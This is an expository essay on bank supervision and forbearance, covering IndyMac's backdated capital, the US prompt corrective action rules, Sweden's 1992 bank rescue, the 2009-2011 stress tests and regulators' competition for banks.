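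In May 2008 IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have put its capital ratio for 31 March below 10%. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes what followed. On a 9 May conference call with the auditor and the OTS's regional director, IndyMac's chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed without asking for any documents. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac recorded $18 million of it in the earlier quarter, the amount it needed to reach 10%. The auditors told the inspector general that they had accepted this only because the OTS had approved it.

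The OTS closed IndyMac on 11 July, nine weeks after the call, and the inspector general put the estimated loss to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion. The $18 million bookkeeping entry can explain little of that loss, but it let IndyMac keep its access to brokered deposits without a waiver from the FDIC, whose fund was at risk. According to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, IndyMac lost that access on 1 July, when a lower rating from the OTS finally allowed the FDIC to act.

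The inspector general found backdated capital at five other institutions. At one, OTS examiners objected in advance, but the institution backdated the capital anyway and the OTS let the entry stand. The institution's finance chief had warned the examiners that losing "well capitalised" status could cut off its funding. At another, the OTS's senior deputy director ordered the backdating after a regional official explained that the paperwork did not support it. The OTS reversed the entry in only one of the six cases.

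An OTS spokesman told the International Business Times, in *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*, that the entries would have been acceptable if each parent had signed a note promising the money, so the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file". IndyMac's parent had about $18.3 million in cash when the quarter ended on 31 March, but such a note is a binding debt, and without one IndyMac had no claim on that cash. The senior deputy director had ordered one institution to backdate its capital, and by February 2009 that institution was in the lowest of the five capital classes.

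## Prompt corrective action, the US rule of 1991

IndyMac needed that $18 million in the earlier quarter because US law tied how supervisors treated a bank to its capital ratio. Congress had passed the law, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, in December 1991, while the government was still paying for the savings and loan crisis. Supervisors of commercial banks had been lenient too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervisors had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. They had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bankers.

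The law's prompt corrective action provisions reduce that discretion, because Congress could not make officials want to close a bank. As a bank's capital ratio falls past set levels, its supervisor must take increasingly severe steps, ending with closure.

### The five capital categories

Supervisors compare three ratios with set levels. Two of them divide capital by risk-weighted assets. One of these counts all the capital that supervisors accept, and the other counts only Tier 1 capital, which is mainly the shareholders' own money. The third, the leverage ratio, divides Tier 1 capital by total assets. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the levels that applied during the 2008 crisis.

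| Category | Total capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Tier 1 capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Leverage ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | |

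A bank has to meet all three levels to be in one of the top two categories. Tangible equity is roughly Tier 1 capital without goodwill and similar assets, so counting goodwill as capital, which kept insolvent S&Ls open in the 1980s, can't keep a bank out of the lowest category.

Congress let supervisors set most of these levels. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, only forbids them from setting the critical level below 2%. Supervisors can relax the other levels, but only through a regulation that applies to every bank they oversee.

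### A bank that falls through the categories

Suppose a bank has debts of 940 and loses money on property loans for a year. For simplicity, assume its leverage ratio always determines its category and all its capital is tangible equity.

| End of quarter | Assets | Capital | Leverage ratio (%) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0 | Well capitalised |
| 2 | 985 | 45 | 4.6 | Adequately capitalised |
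| 3 | 975 | 35 | 3.6 | Undercapitalised |
| 4 | 965 | 25 | 2.6 | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 5 | 955 | 15 | 1.6 | Critically undercapitalised |

After the second quarter, the bank needs an FDIC waiver to take brokered deposits. It can't pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised, which here means no more than about 6.

After the third quarter, the bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the supervisor has about 60 days to respond. The supervisor may accept the plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank can't grow, open branches or enter a new line of business without special permission. The FDIC had put similar limits on the savings banks it helped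 in the 1980s.

After the fourth quarter, the supervisor must take at least one action from a list that includes forcing the bank to shrink and dismissing its managers. By default, the supervisor must also restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, cap the interest it pays on deposits, and make it sell shares or merge, and can skip any of these only after finding that it would not help. Senior executives can't receive a bonus or a pay rise without written approval.

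After the fifth quarter, the supervisor has 90 days to close the bank by appointing a receiver, who takes it over and sells its assets. To do anything else, the supervisor has to explain in writing why the alternative is better and get the agreement of the FDIC, which will have to pay if the bank fails anyway. That permission lapses after another 90 days unless the two agencies renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low, the supervisor has to close it. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, improving and complying with its plan. Even then, the heads of both agencies have to certify personally that they don't expect it to fail. An ordinary case can therefore last about a year.

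### Least cost, the inspector general and the systemic-risk exception

Once a bank has closed, the FDIC must deal with it using the method that costs the insurance fund least. Before 1991, the FDIC could use any method that cost less than paying off the insured depositors and selling the bank's assets.

Suppose the bank in the example owes 840 to insured depositors and 100 to people whose deposits exceed the insurance limit, and its assets sell for 764, or 80% of their book value. If the FDIC pays the insured depositors and shares the proceeds with the uninsured ones, it loses about 157 and they lose about 19. If another bank offers to take over all the deposits and assets if the FDIC pays it 150, the FDIC has to accept. If the other bank demands 165, the FDIC has to refuse, although the deal would have protected all the depositors. Large depositors who understand this have a good reason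 to withdraw their money early.

If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must also write a report within six months that explains the loss, reviews the agency's supervision and recommends changes. Anyone can request the report. Congress originally set the threshold at $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater, and temporarily raised it to $200 million in 2010, after hundreds of failures. The prospect of a report should make an official feel more of the later cost of waiting (the *q* of the earlier example), though the official may have left by the time it appears.

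The law allows an exception to the least-cost rule when following it would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must first recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President. Officials can therefore still protect all of a bank's creditors in a crisis, but they must take responsibility for that decision by name.

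### The quiet years and the failures of 2007 to 2010

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Banks also built up capital, and FDIC officials told the GAO that many did so to stay clear of the triggers. But the economy was growing, and new international capital requirements took effect in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the 1991 law contributed. The few bank failures in the late 1990s and early 2000s were unexpectedly expensive. Research from the 1990s had already found that most banks at serious risk of failing between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the new rule.

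For its 2011 review, the GAO examined every bank that became undercapitalised or failed between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Became undercapitalised, then failed | 270 |
| Became undercapitalised, still troubled | 223 |
| Became undercapitalised, dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Became undercapitalised, recovered | 30 |
| Failed without first becoming undercapitalised | 25 |

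All 270 failures in the first row cost the insurance fund money. Their median loss was 27.7% of assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that never became undercapitalised before failing. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, the GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison is weak evidence of what the rule achieved, because all of these banks were subject to it. The 25 had failed before their reported capital dropped below the minimum, in some cases because they ran out of cash. The timing of supervisors' actions is more informative. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, supervisors had put 82.5% on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But in many cases they took no enforcement action, or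 acted only days before the bank failed or became undercapitalised. They could have acted sooner, because the law let them act against an unsafe bank whatever its capital ratio.

### Losses before and after the reform

Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared the bank failures of 1986–92 with those of 2007–13. Their sample, which excluded new and very large banks, had 713 failures among 12,658 banks in the earlier period and 306 among 6,590 in the later one. For each period, they estimated which banks would fail and what the failures would cost, using banks' accounts from just before the crisis and house prices and unemployment in each bank's home state. They then estimated how the banks of one period would have fared in the conditions of the other.

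Banks were sturdier in 2006 than in 1985. Their capital averaged about 11% of assets, up from 8.5%. In the earlier crisis, 5.7% of banks failed. With 2006 balance sheets, 3.3% would have failed, even though banks in 2006 had lent far more to property developers. But the recession after 2007 was much worse, and in those conditions 11.6% of the 1985 banks would have failed.

The FDIC's losses across all failed commercial banks rose from about 14% of assets (minus any remaining book capital) in the earlier period to about 24% in the later one. Neither riskier lending nor the deeper recession explained the increase. The published version, *A comparison of community bank failures and FDIC losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2019), reached the same conclusion.

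Supervisors had mostly obeyed the rule. In the last quarter before failure, a bank's capital averaged about −1.5% of assets in the earlier period and 1.5% in the later one. But when a bank failed, its assets were typically worth only 75% to 85% of the value in its accounts, and an extra three percentage points of capital can't cover that gap. In the example above, supervisors close the bank when its capital is 15, and its assets sell for 764, leaving a shortfall of 176. If they had waited until its capital was −14, as they might have done in the 1980s, the same 20% discount would have left a shortfall of 199.

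The comparison is an imperfect test of the 1991 law because other things changed between the two periods, and the government supported banks on a huge scale after 2008. Some of the discount may also reflect a shortage of buyers. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the original hope that closing banks while they still had capital would spare the fund large losses.

### A trigger that is late and adjustable

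Reported capital falls only when a bank records a loss, and borrowers usually stop paying well before that. At the end of 2007, loans in arrears and similar bad assets made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. By early 2009, these shares were 10.1% and 2.7%. The GAO found that such measures gave one to two years' warning of failure.

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the cost of this delay by studying 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. They kept the 2% trigger but measured capital differently. They reduced the value of each bank's bad assets by standard percentages, whatever the bank had recorded (Hellegaard, 2017, *Closing Failing Banks Sooner Could Save Billions of Dollars*).

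The bank in the example had reported capital of 45 at the end of its second quarter. If it had 90 of bad loans and a standard reduction of 30% was applied to them, its capital would have been 18, or 1.9% of its remaining assets. It would have counted as critically undercapitalised three quarters earlier.

On this measure, the 433 banks fell below 2% an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Cole and White estimate that the delay cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's $49.8 billion total cost for these banks. Their estimate, like Bartholomew's for the S&Ls, leaves out weak banks that recovered.

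Reported capital also depends on decisions by bankers and supervisors. Balla and colleagues found that banks that had booked a lot of interest as income before collecting it were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more. Such interest can be a sign that a bank is treating doubtful loans as sound. If the examiner objects, reported capital falls and the rule applies. Otherwise, the bank passes without anyone breaking the law.

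Stricter examination appears to make bank failures less costly. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the state ones tend to be more lenient. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) compares banks that happened to be due for a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis with banks due for a state one. The two groups had looked much alike before the crisis. The federal examiners made banks recognise more losses, and among the banks that failed, those under strict supervision did so about 432 days sooner. Their failures cost the deposit insurance fund about nine percentage points less of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 22%.

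The cost estimate rests on only 116 failures and is weakly significant. But all of these banks were subject to the same 1991 law, so a difference of more than a year shows that the law left supervisors a lot of discretion. Strictness also restrained lending, which grew about six percentage points less at strictly supervised banks between 2008 and 2013. Some of the missing loans would have gone to borrowers who couldn't repay, but Correia and colleagues think some sound borrowers probably lost credit as well.

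### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve, its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed in March 2023. Most of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had invested them mainly in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value, as the S&Ls' mortgages had four decades earlier, and customers began to withdraw their money.

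The bank's regulatory capital hardly reflected this. SVB did not have to deduct losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, and it had chosen, as the rules allowed, not to deduct losses on bonds it might sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) notes that SVB qualified as well capitalised in 2022. Its capital then ran out within days, when it had to sell bonds at a loss to pay departing depositors, and prompt corrective action never applied to it.

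SVB and Signature Bank failed on the same weekend. Supervisors had identified numerous concerns at both banks as early as 2018 but did not issue an enforcement action against either, according to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024). GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review from April 2023, reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded SVB in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. No deadline applied, because SVB's capital ratios were above the minimum.

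On 12 March 2023 the Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards, used the systemic-risk exception for SVB and Signature, which let the FDIC protect all their depositors, including those above the insurance limit. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reviews the government's efforts to stop the failures from spreading. The decision did not protect shareholders, but it showed large depositors at other banks that they might not lose money either, which gives them less reason to check whether their own bank is sound.

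### The case for the rule

Supervisors told the GAO in 2011 that the rule had helped them. State officials could point to it when under pressure to keep a bank open, and many had closed so few banks since the early 1990s that they needed the instructions. The 90-day deadline gave the FDIC time to find buyers and the buyers time to inspect the bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. The rule still applied if a bank contested another enforcement order.

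These officials were assessing a system they ran, but the timing of closures supports them. After 2007 supervisors usually closed a bank while its books still showed some capital, which they had often not done with the S&Ls. Among banks that became undercapitalised and later failed, nearly half failed within two quarters. Some of that speed reflects how quickly the economy collapsed, but supervisors did not return to the long, open forbearance of the 1980s at ordinary banks. The government treated very large banks differently, and in 2008 it gave Citibank protection against losses instead of closing it.

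The rule therefore seems to have shortened the delay after a bank reports too little capital, but to have done little about the delay before that report. By Cole and White's upper estimate, the remaining delay accounted for nearly as large a share of the total cost as delay had at the S&Ls, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. The 1991 law did not solve the problem of forbearance, but the losses after 2007 do not show that it had no effect.

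### Attempts to change the triggers

The GAO recommended in 2011 that supervisors consider adding triggers other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted some change to the rule. Supervisors generally agreed with the recommendation, but by April 2023 they had considered such triggers without adding any. An earlier trigger would also apply to some healthy banks, and a bank that fears setting it off may cut its lending.

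Supervisors have made the capital levels stricter. Since 2015, a bank has needed Tier 1 capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets to count as well capitalised, up from 6%, and has also had to meet a separate minimum for common equity. Neither change affects when a bank records a loss. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ordered a study of Cole and White's alternative ratio, but it never became law.

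After SVB failed, regulators proposed that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets should count gains and losses on the bonds they might sell in their capital. That would have made SVB's capital more realistic, but most of its losses were on bonds it had classed as held to maturity, which the proposal did not cover. In 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would rewrite the wider package of capital rules that contained the proposal. By February 2026, when Correia and colleagues presented their results, the debate in Washington had moved to reforming and consolidating bank supervision. They cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that supervision restricts credit too much.

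## Sweden in 1992 and the US stress tests of 2009

When a supervisor makes banks admit their losses early, some turn out to be insolvent, and somebody has to cover the shortfall. The insurer of the American S&Ls could not afford to, and Japan's government did not ask for enough money until 1998. Sweden in 1992 and the United States in 2009 promised the money first and then made their largest banks open their books.

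### The Swedish guarantee

Sweden lifted its limits on bank lending in 1985. Lending grew by about 16% a year until 1990, and much of the money went into commercial property. *Managing and preventing financial crises*, by Andersson and Viotti, reports that property prices then fell by more than half in 18 months. The seven largest banks, which held about 90% of the market, lost the equivalent of 12% of Sweden's annual GDP on their loans.

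The government was slow to see the extent of the problem. In October 1991 the head of the supervisory agency telephoned Urban Bäckström at the finance ministry to warn that a large bank had used up its capital. Bäckström, who later ran the central bank, describes the call in *What Lessons Can Be Learned from Recent Financial Crises?* For almost a year the ministry dealt with each weak bank separately. It bought new shares in Nordbanken, which the state already controlled, and guaranteed a loan to a savings bank, Första Sparbanken.

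Gota Bank became insolvent on 9 September 1992, as speculators were attacking the Swedish krona. Swedish banks depended on short-term loans from abroad, and foreign lenders were pulling out. On 24 September the government and the Social Democratic opposition jointly announced that the state would protect all creditors of Swedish banks, but not shareholders. Parliament approved the guarantee in December and set no limit on its cost. Jonung (2009) explains in *The Swedish model for resolving the banking crisis of 1991-93* that Finland's parliament had capped its bank support and later had to raise the cap, which did considerable political damage.

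The agreement also made it harder for either party to gain politically from the cost of the rescues. The Social Democrats had deregulated lending, and the centre-right government was in office when the loans went bad, so each could have blamed the other. Instead, the opposition had a say in the new agency that handled the rescues. Officials have less to fear from revealing losses when both parties back them.

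### How the Bank Support Authority sorted the banks

The new agency, the Bank Support Authority, was separate from both the supervisor and the central bank. As Bäckström describes it, the authority could let banks delay reporting their losses and write them down gradually out of income, or it could make them disclose all their expected losses at the start. He cites the American S&Ls as an example of how the first method can go wrong. The authority chose disclosure at the start. A bank that wanted help had to open its books, and the authority valued its loans and property by the same criteria as other banks'.

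It then forecast each bank's earnings and capital over the next three to five years to see whether the bank could stay above the 8% minimum, or get back to it, after taking all its expected losses.

| Group | Forecast | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capital falls but stays above 8% | Owners supply any new capital | SEB |
| B | Capital drops below 8% for a time, then recovers | Owners supply capital and the state adds a guarantee | Föreningsbanken |
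| C | Capital heads below zero, with no prospect of profit | The state closes the bank or merges it with a stronger one | Gota Bank |

Under the authority's rules, a bank's owners had to lose as much as the state put in. Föreningsbanken, for example, got a promise that the state would buy new shares if its capital ratio fell below 9%. According to Yale New Bagehot's *Broad-Based Capital Injections*, a case study of the programme, these shares would at first have carried no votes. If the bank had not bought them back within a set number of years, they would have become ordinary shares with strong voting rights, sharply reducing the old owners' stake. The bank never used the guarantee. SEB raised money from its own shareholders, and private share issues across the large banks totalled SEK 13 billion.

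This fits the model of Martynova and colleagues, in which the threat of losing control makes owners raise capital. In a history of the crisis, the economist Englund (2015) says he thinks private investors might have held back without that threat, but adds that an outsider can't easily tell how much it mattered. The economy was also about to recover, which would have made bank shares more attractive anyway.

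Gota's shareholders demanded compensation when the state took their bank, claiming it still had some value. A court agreed with the government that the bank was insolvent. To avoid another such dispute, parliament let the authority take over any bank whose capital ratio fell below 2%, a trigger much like the one the US Congress had adopted in 1991.

Sweden's sorting of banks was never seriously tested, because the only banks that needed state capital after the guarantee were Nordbanken and Gota, and the state owned both. Almost all the bad loans depended on commercial property, so forecasting a bank's future largely meant guessing property prices.

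### Securum and the reporting of losses

In October 1992 Nordbanken moved its worst assets into a separate company called Securum. Securum paid SEK 50 billion for loans and other assets with a face value of 67 billion, a discount of about a quarter. Some economists think even that price was too high and gave Nordbanken a hidden subsidy. But the state had bought out the bank's last private shareholders that summer, so no private owner gained from any subsidy.

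Securum started with SEK 24 billion in capital, enough to hold property for up to 15 years instead of selling it in a slump, but it dealt with most of its 3,000 loans by mid-1994. About 70% of the companies that owed it money went bankrupt, though many of these carried on under new owners. Japanese banks were meanwhile lending similar companies the money to pay their interest.

Securum also ended up with around 2,500 properties. It made most of its sales in 1996 and 1997, at 5% to 10% below comparable market prices, and closed at the end of 1997. Property prices rose sharply over the next three years, so the state would have earned more by waiting, though nobody could have counted on that in 1996.

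Englund's figures on when banks reported their loan losses are the most direct evidence on whether public money made them more honest.

| Bank | Relationship with the state | Share of 1991–96 losses reported by the end of 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Nordbanken and Gota | State put in capital early | 94% |
| Handelsbanken | Never asked for support | 74% |
| SEB | Held talks but wanted to avoid state ownership | 65% |

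Nordbanken and Gota, the two banks with public capital, had little left to hide. SEB still had a reason to report its losses slowly, since its owners might have lost the bank if it had reported them all at once. So harsh terms can push owners to raise capital but also tempt them to delay reporting losses. There were only four banks, though, and the pattern may have other causes. Nordbanken and Gota were the weakest, and their loans may have gone bad sooner.

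Swedish supervisors also tightened accounting rules during the crisis, the opposite of what happened in 2008. Jonung considers this a mistake because it put extra pressure on banks at the worst time. He says the new rules were reasonable but should have come earlier.

### What the rescue cost Sweden

In 1995 the finance ministry published its own count of SEK 65 billion in capital and guarantees, more than 98% of which went to Nordbanken, Gota and their asset companies. Jonung puts the gross cost at 3.6% of GDP, and Bäckström at just over 4%.

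The net cost depends on when the counting stops and what interest rate the state charges itself.

| Estimate | Counts up to | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jennergren and Näslund | 1997 | SEK 35 billion, or 2.1% of 1997 GDP |
| Barr and Pierrou | 2013 | 1.5% of 1991 GDP |
| Jonung | About 2007 | Close to zero |

Englund reports the first two. The 2013 figure includes the state's gains from Nordea, the large Nordic bank that Nordbanken became, and some losses on government housing loans. There is no official estimate of the net cost. All three figures are small compared with the damage to the wider economy. Output fell for three years, and government debt rose from 44% of GDP in 1990 to 75% in 1995.

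Sweden also had advantages that other countries lacked. It had only six major banks. Its debt was low enough in 1990 for investors to believe an unlimited guarantee, and the next election was two years away. Most importantly, the central bank gave up defending the krona on 19 November 1992, eight weeks after the guarantee. The currency fell by about 20% by the end of the year, and exports grew by 8% in 1993 and 13% in 1994. Borrowers could pay their debts again, and interest rates came down. Japan had no such export boom to help its banks, and a country whose trading partners are all in crisis can't expect one.

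### The American test of 2009

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies began stress tests of the 19 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These firms held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, according to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The Treasury had already put public money into many of them. It now offered more to any that the tests found short of capital and that could not raise it privately within six months.

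The 2009 US stress test estimated how much capital each firm would have left after a deep recession. In the harsher of its two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and 7% in 2010. Each firm estimated its losses and income for the two years, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists checked and adjusted the figures. Under this scenario, each firm still had to have common equity (the shareholders' basic stake) of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and Tier 1 capital of at least 6%.

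Suppose a firm has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and common equity of 50. Over two years, it expects to earn 60 before losses and to lose 90. Ignoring tax and dividends, it ends with equity of 20, or 2% of risk-weighted assets. It has to raise another 20 now to meet the 4% minimum, even though its current ratio is 5%.

The agencies published the results firm by firm on 7 May. In the harsher scenario, the 19 firms would lose $599 billion over two years, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the 1930s. Ten firms needed more capital.

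| Firm | Capital to raise ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 5.5 |
| Six others | 10.0 |
| Total | 74.6 |

The gap was $185 billion when measured from the end of 2008. Citigroup accounted for half of that, and it closed most of its own gap by swapping preferred shares, including the government's, for common shares. A swap like this gives a bank more equity to absorb losses but brings in no cash.

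The ten firms had added more than $77 billion in common equity by November, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). Only GMAC, a car lender, needed more public capital to meet its target. Like Föreningsbanken, the other firms never used the public support they were offered.

In 2010, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the firms' share prices. They found that investors had mostly worked out in advance which firms would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse at firms whose shortfall was larger than expected. This is good evidence that the results contained new information, but weaker evidence that the test ended the panic, because American share prices had been rising since 9 March, two months before the results came out.

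### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European authorities also ran a test in 2009 but kept each bank's result secret, and few people found the test credible, according to the World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from the success of US bank stress tests?* (2015). The authorities published each bank's results in the next two tests.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 91 | 90 |
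| Banks that failed | 7 | 8 |
| Capital shortfall (€ billion) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Banks that passed and soon needed rescue | Allied Irish Banks, Bank of Ireland | Dexia, Bankia |

Ireland had to ask for international loans four months after the 2010 European test, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Belgian-French lender, passed the 2011 test with one of the better scores, but the governments backing it had to break it up that October. Spain took over Bankia the following May.

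Neither European stress test assumed that a eurozone government would default, although investors were worried that one might. In December 2011 the European Banking Authority, which had run the second test, valued government bonds at market prices and raised the required capital ratio from 5% to 9%. The banks' capital shortfall came to €115 billion. Five months earlier the authority had told investors that €2.5 billion was enough, though the higher target accounts for much of the difference.

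The eurozone's rescue fund could lend to governments but could not put capital directly into banks. If a supervisor had found a large capital shortfall at an Irish or Spanish bank, the cost would therefore have fallen on a government that was already struggling to borrow.

### Money, disclosure or timing

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2016) models why a government with less money to spend would run a softer test. If a government reveals little, investors can't tell good banks from bad ones and avoid them all. If it reveals a lot, creditors may run from the banks that look weak. Suppose two banks out of ten are short by 10 each. A government with 20 to spend can name them and fill the gap, and the other eight can then borrow normally. A government with only 5 has a reason to keep the test vague. The richer government can even end up spending less, since good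 news about the sound banks helps them raise money on their own.

Disclosure alone clearly wasn't enough, because the European tests of 2010 and 2011 published a great deal about each bank and still didn't reassure anyone for long. Money alone wasn't enough either. Japan had plenty available for its banks from February 1998, but they took little of it, and without a thorough public count of the losses, many bad loans stayed hidden for years.

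Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The American results came out after the worst of the panic had passed, and the European ones while a debt crisis was getting worse. A softer American test might also have looked like a success, and a stricter European one might have set off runs. Sweden is better evidence that the money mattered, because its government made the promise at the worst moment of the crisis. Even there, the krona fell eight weeks later, and its fall accounted for much of the recovery. Ready money seems to make strict supervision possible, but these cases probably can't show how much it achieves by itself.

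Swedish banks lent recklessly in the 1980s even though the country had no deposit insurance, so the lack of a formal promise had not kept them careful. This weakens the usual objection to a backstop like Sweden's later guarantee of every creditor, which is that it encourages the risks it covers. Englund also found no clear case of a Swedish bank gambling for resurrection during the crisis, although several had very little capital left. After the crisis, Swedish banks kept more capital above the minimum than they had before.

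That is reassuring about one small country with a new agency examining its banks' books. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where the government had shown that it would support 19 named firms and had left most of their shareholders in place. The Swedish state ended its guarantee in 1996 and replaced it with deposit insurance funded by the banks.

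## Supervisors who compete for banks and supervisors at a distance

Unlike the Swedish banks, American banks can often choose their supervisor, because the agency that licenses a bank also supervises it, and a bank can apply for a different licence. In 2006 a large mortgage lender could be a national bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a savings institution under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Both agencies relied on fees from the institutions they supervised.

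### Countrywide and the end of the OTS

Under this arrangement, if a bank left for another supervisor after a harsh examination, the agency lost its fees and the bank got easier treatment anyway. *Neglect and Inaction*, a 2009 report by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that wanted Congress to create a new agency, argued that the OCC and the OTS had come to see banks as customers and avoided action that might drive them to another supervisor.

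Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national bank licence and move $88.9 billion of assets to OTS supervision. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), some people considered the OTS more tolerant. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, instead said in National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd* that the change would align the company's supervision with its "strategic objectives" and give it a competitive advantage. The OTS approved the move, which took effect on 12 March 2007.

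Countrywide also had an innocent reason to switch. The OTS would supervise both the bank and its parent company, which the Federal Reserve had previously supervised. The switch also came too late to explain much of what went wrong. American house prices had already begun to fall by then, so Countrywide must have made many of its bad loans under its earlier supervisors. Bank of America agreed to buy the company in January 2008.

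Washington Mutual better illustrates what fees may do. According to the US Senate's investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the bank had more than $188 billion in insured deposits when it collapsed in September 2008 and had been paying 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. OTS examiners had criticised its lending for years, but the agency mostly relied on the bank's promises to improve. The investigation used the OTS as its case study of regulatory failure.

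Fees can't be the whole explanation, because the OCC depended on them too. The OTS also supervised institutions that specialised in mortgages, so it would have had more failures than other agencies in a housing crash even if it had been equally strict. But a housing crash doesn't explain why the OTS let IndyMac backdate its capital.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over most of its institutions the following July. This was the second time in just over 20 years that Congress had abolished the supervisor of savings institutions. The Act also made it hard for a bank to switch between state and federal licences while under a serious enforcement order. But a bank can still switch before it receives an order. Healthy banks can therefore still choose their supervisor, and the OCC still depends on fees.

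### Europe's postponed market-risk rules

A bank can also move business, especially trading in shares, bonds and derivatives, to a country with easier rules without changing its licence. The 2008 crisis showed that banks had too little capital to absorb losses on such trading, so the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, wrote the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The committee adopted these rules in January 2016 and revised them in 2019. Its members agreed to apply them from 2022, then postponed the date to 2023 because of the pandemic.

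EU law allowed the European Commission to delay the rules further, by up to two years, and to amend them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from the standard. The Commission lists its decisions in the *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

| Decision | Effect | Situation abroad, as the Commission described it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Start moves from January 2025 to January 2026 | The US has neither adopted the rules nor made clear when it will |
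| June 2025 | Start moves to January 2027 | Other jurisdictions are failing to make progress |
| June 2026 | Rules start in January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | The new US proposal departs from the standard and has no start date |

The Commission formally kept to the two-year limit on postponement but got around it. After postponing the rules for the full two years, it used its power to amend them and proposed a multiplier that cancels any increase in a bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is optional and specific to each bank, and is available only if the new rules would raise that bank's requirement. In the example below, two banks each need capital of 100 for their trading under the old rules.

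| | Bank A | Bank B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| New rules | 130 | 90 | 220 |
| New rules with the multiplier | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Bank A multiplies its requirement by 100/130, or about 0.77, and Bank B keeps its reduction. Rules that should have raised the total by 20 instead lower it by 10.

The June 2026 act also weakens a check on banks' own risk models. Under the international standard, a trading desk can use its bank's model only if the profits and losses the model produces stay close enough to the desk's actual ones. A desk that fails this test must use a standard formula. Under the act, failing has no direct effect on the capital requirement for three years. The Commission says that desks can fail even when nothing is wrong with the model, and that other jurisdictions have made the same change. The act also lets banks set the risk of government default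 to zero in their models, as the standard formula already does. The European stress tests of 2010 and 2011 made much the same assumption.

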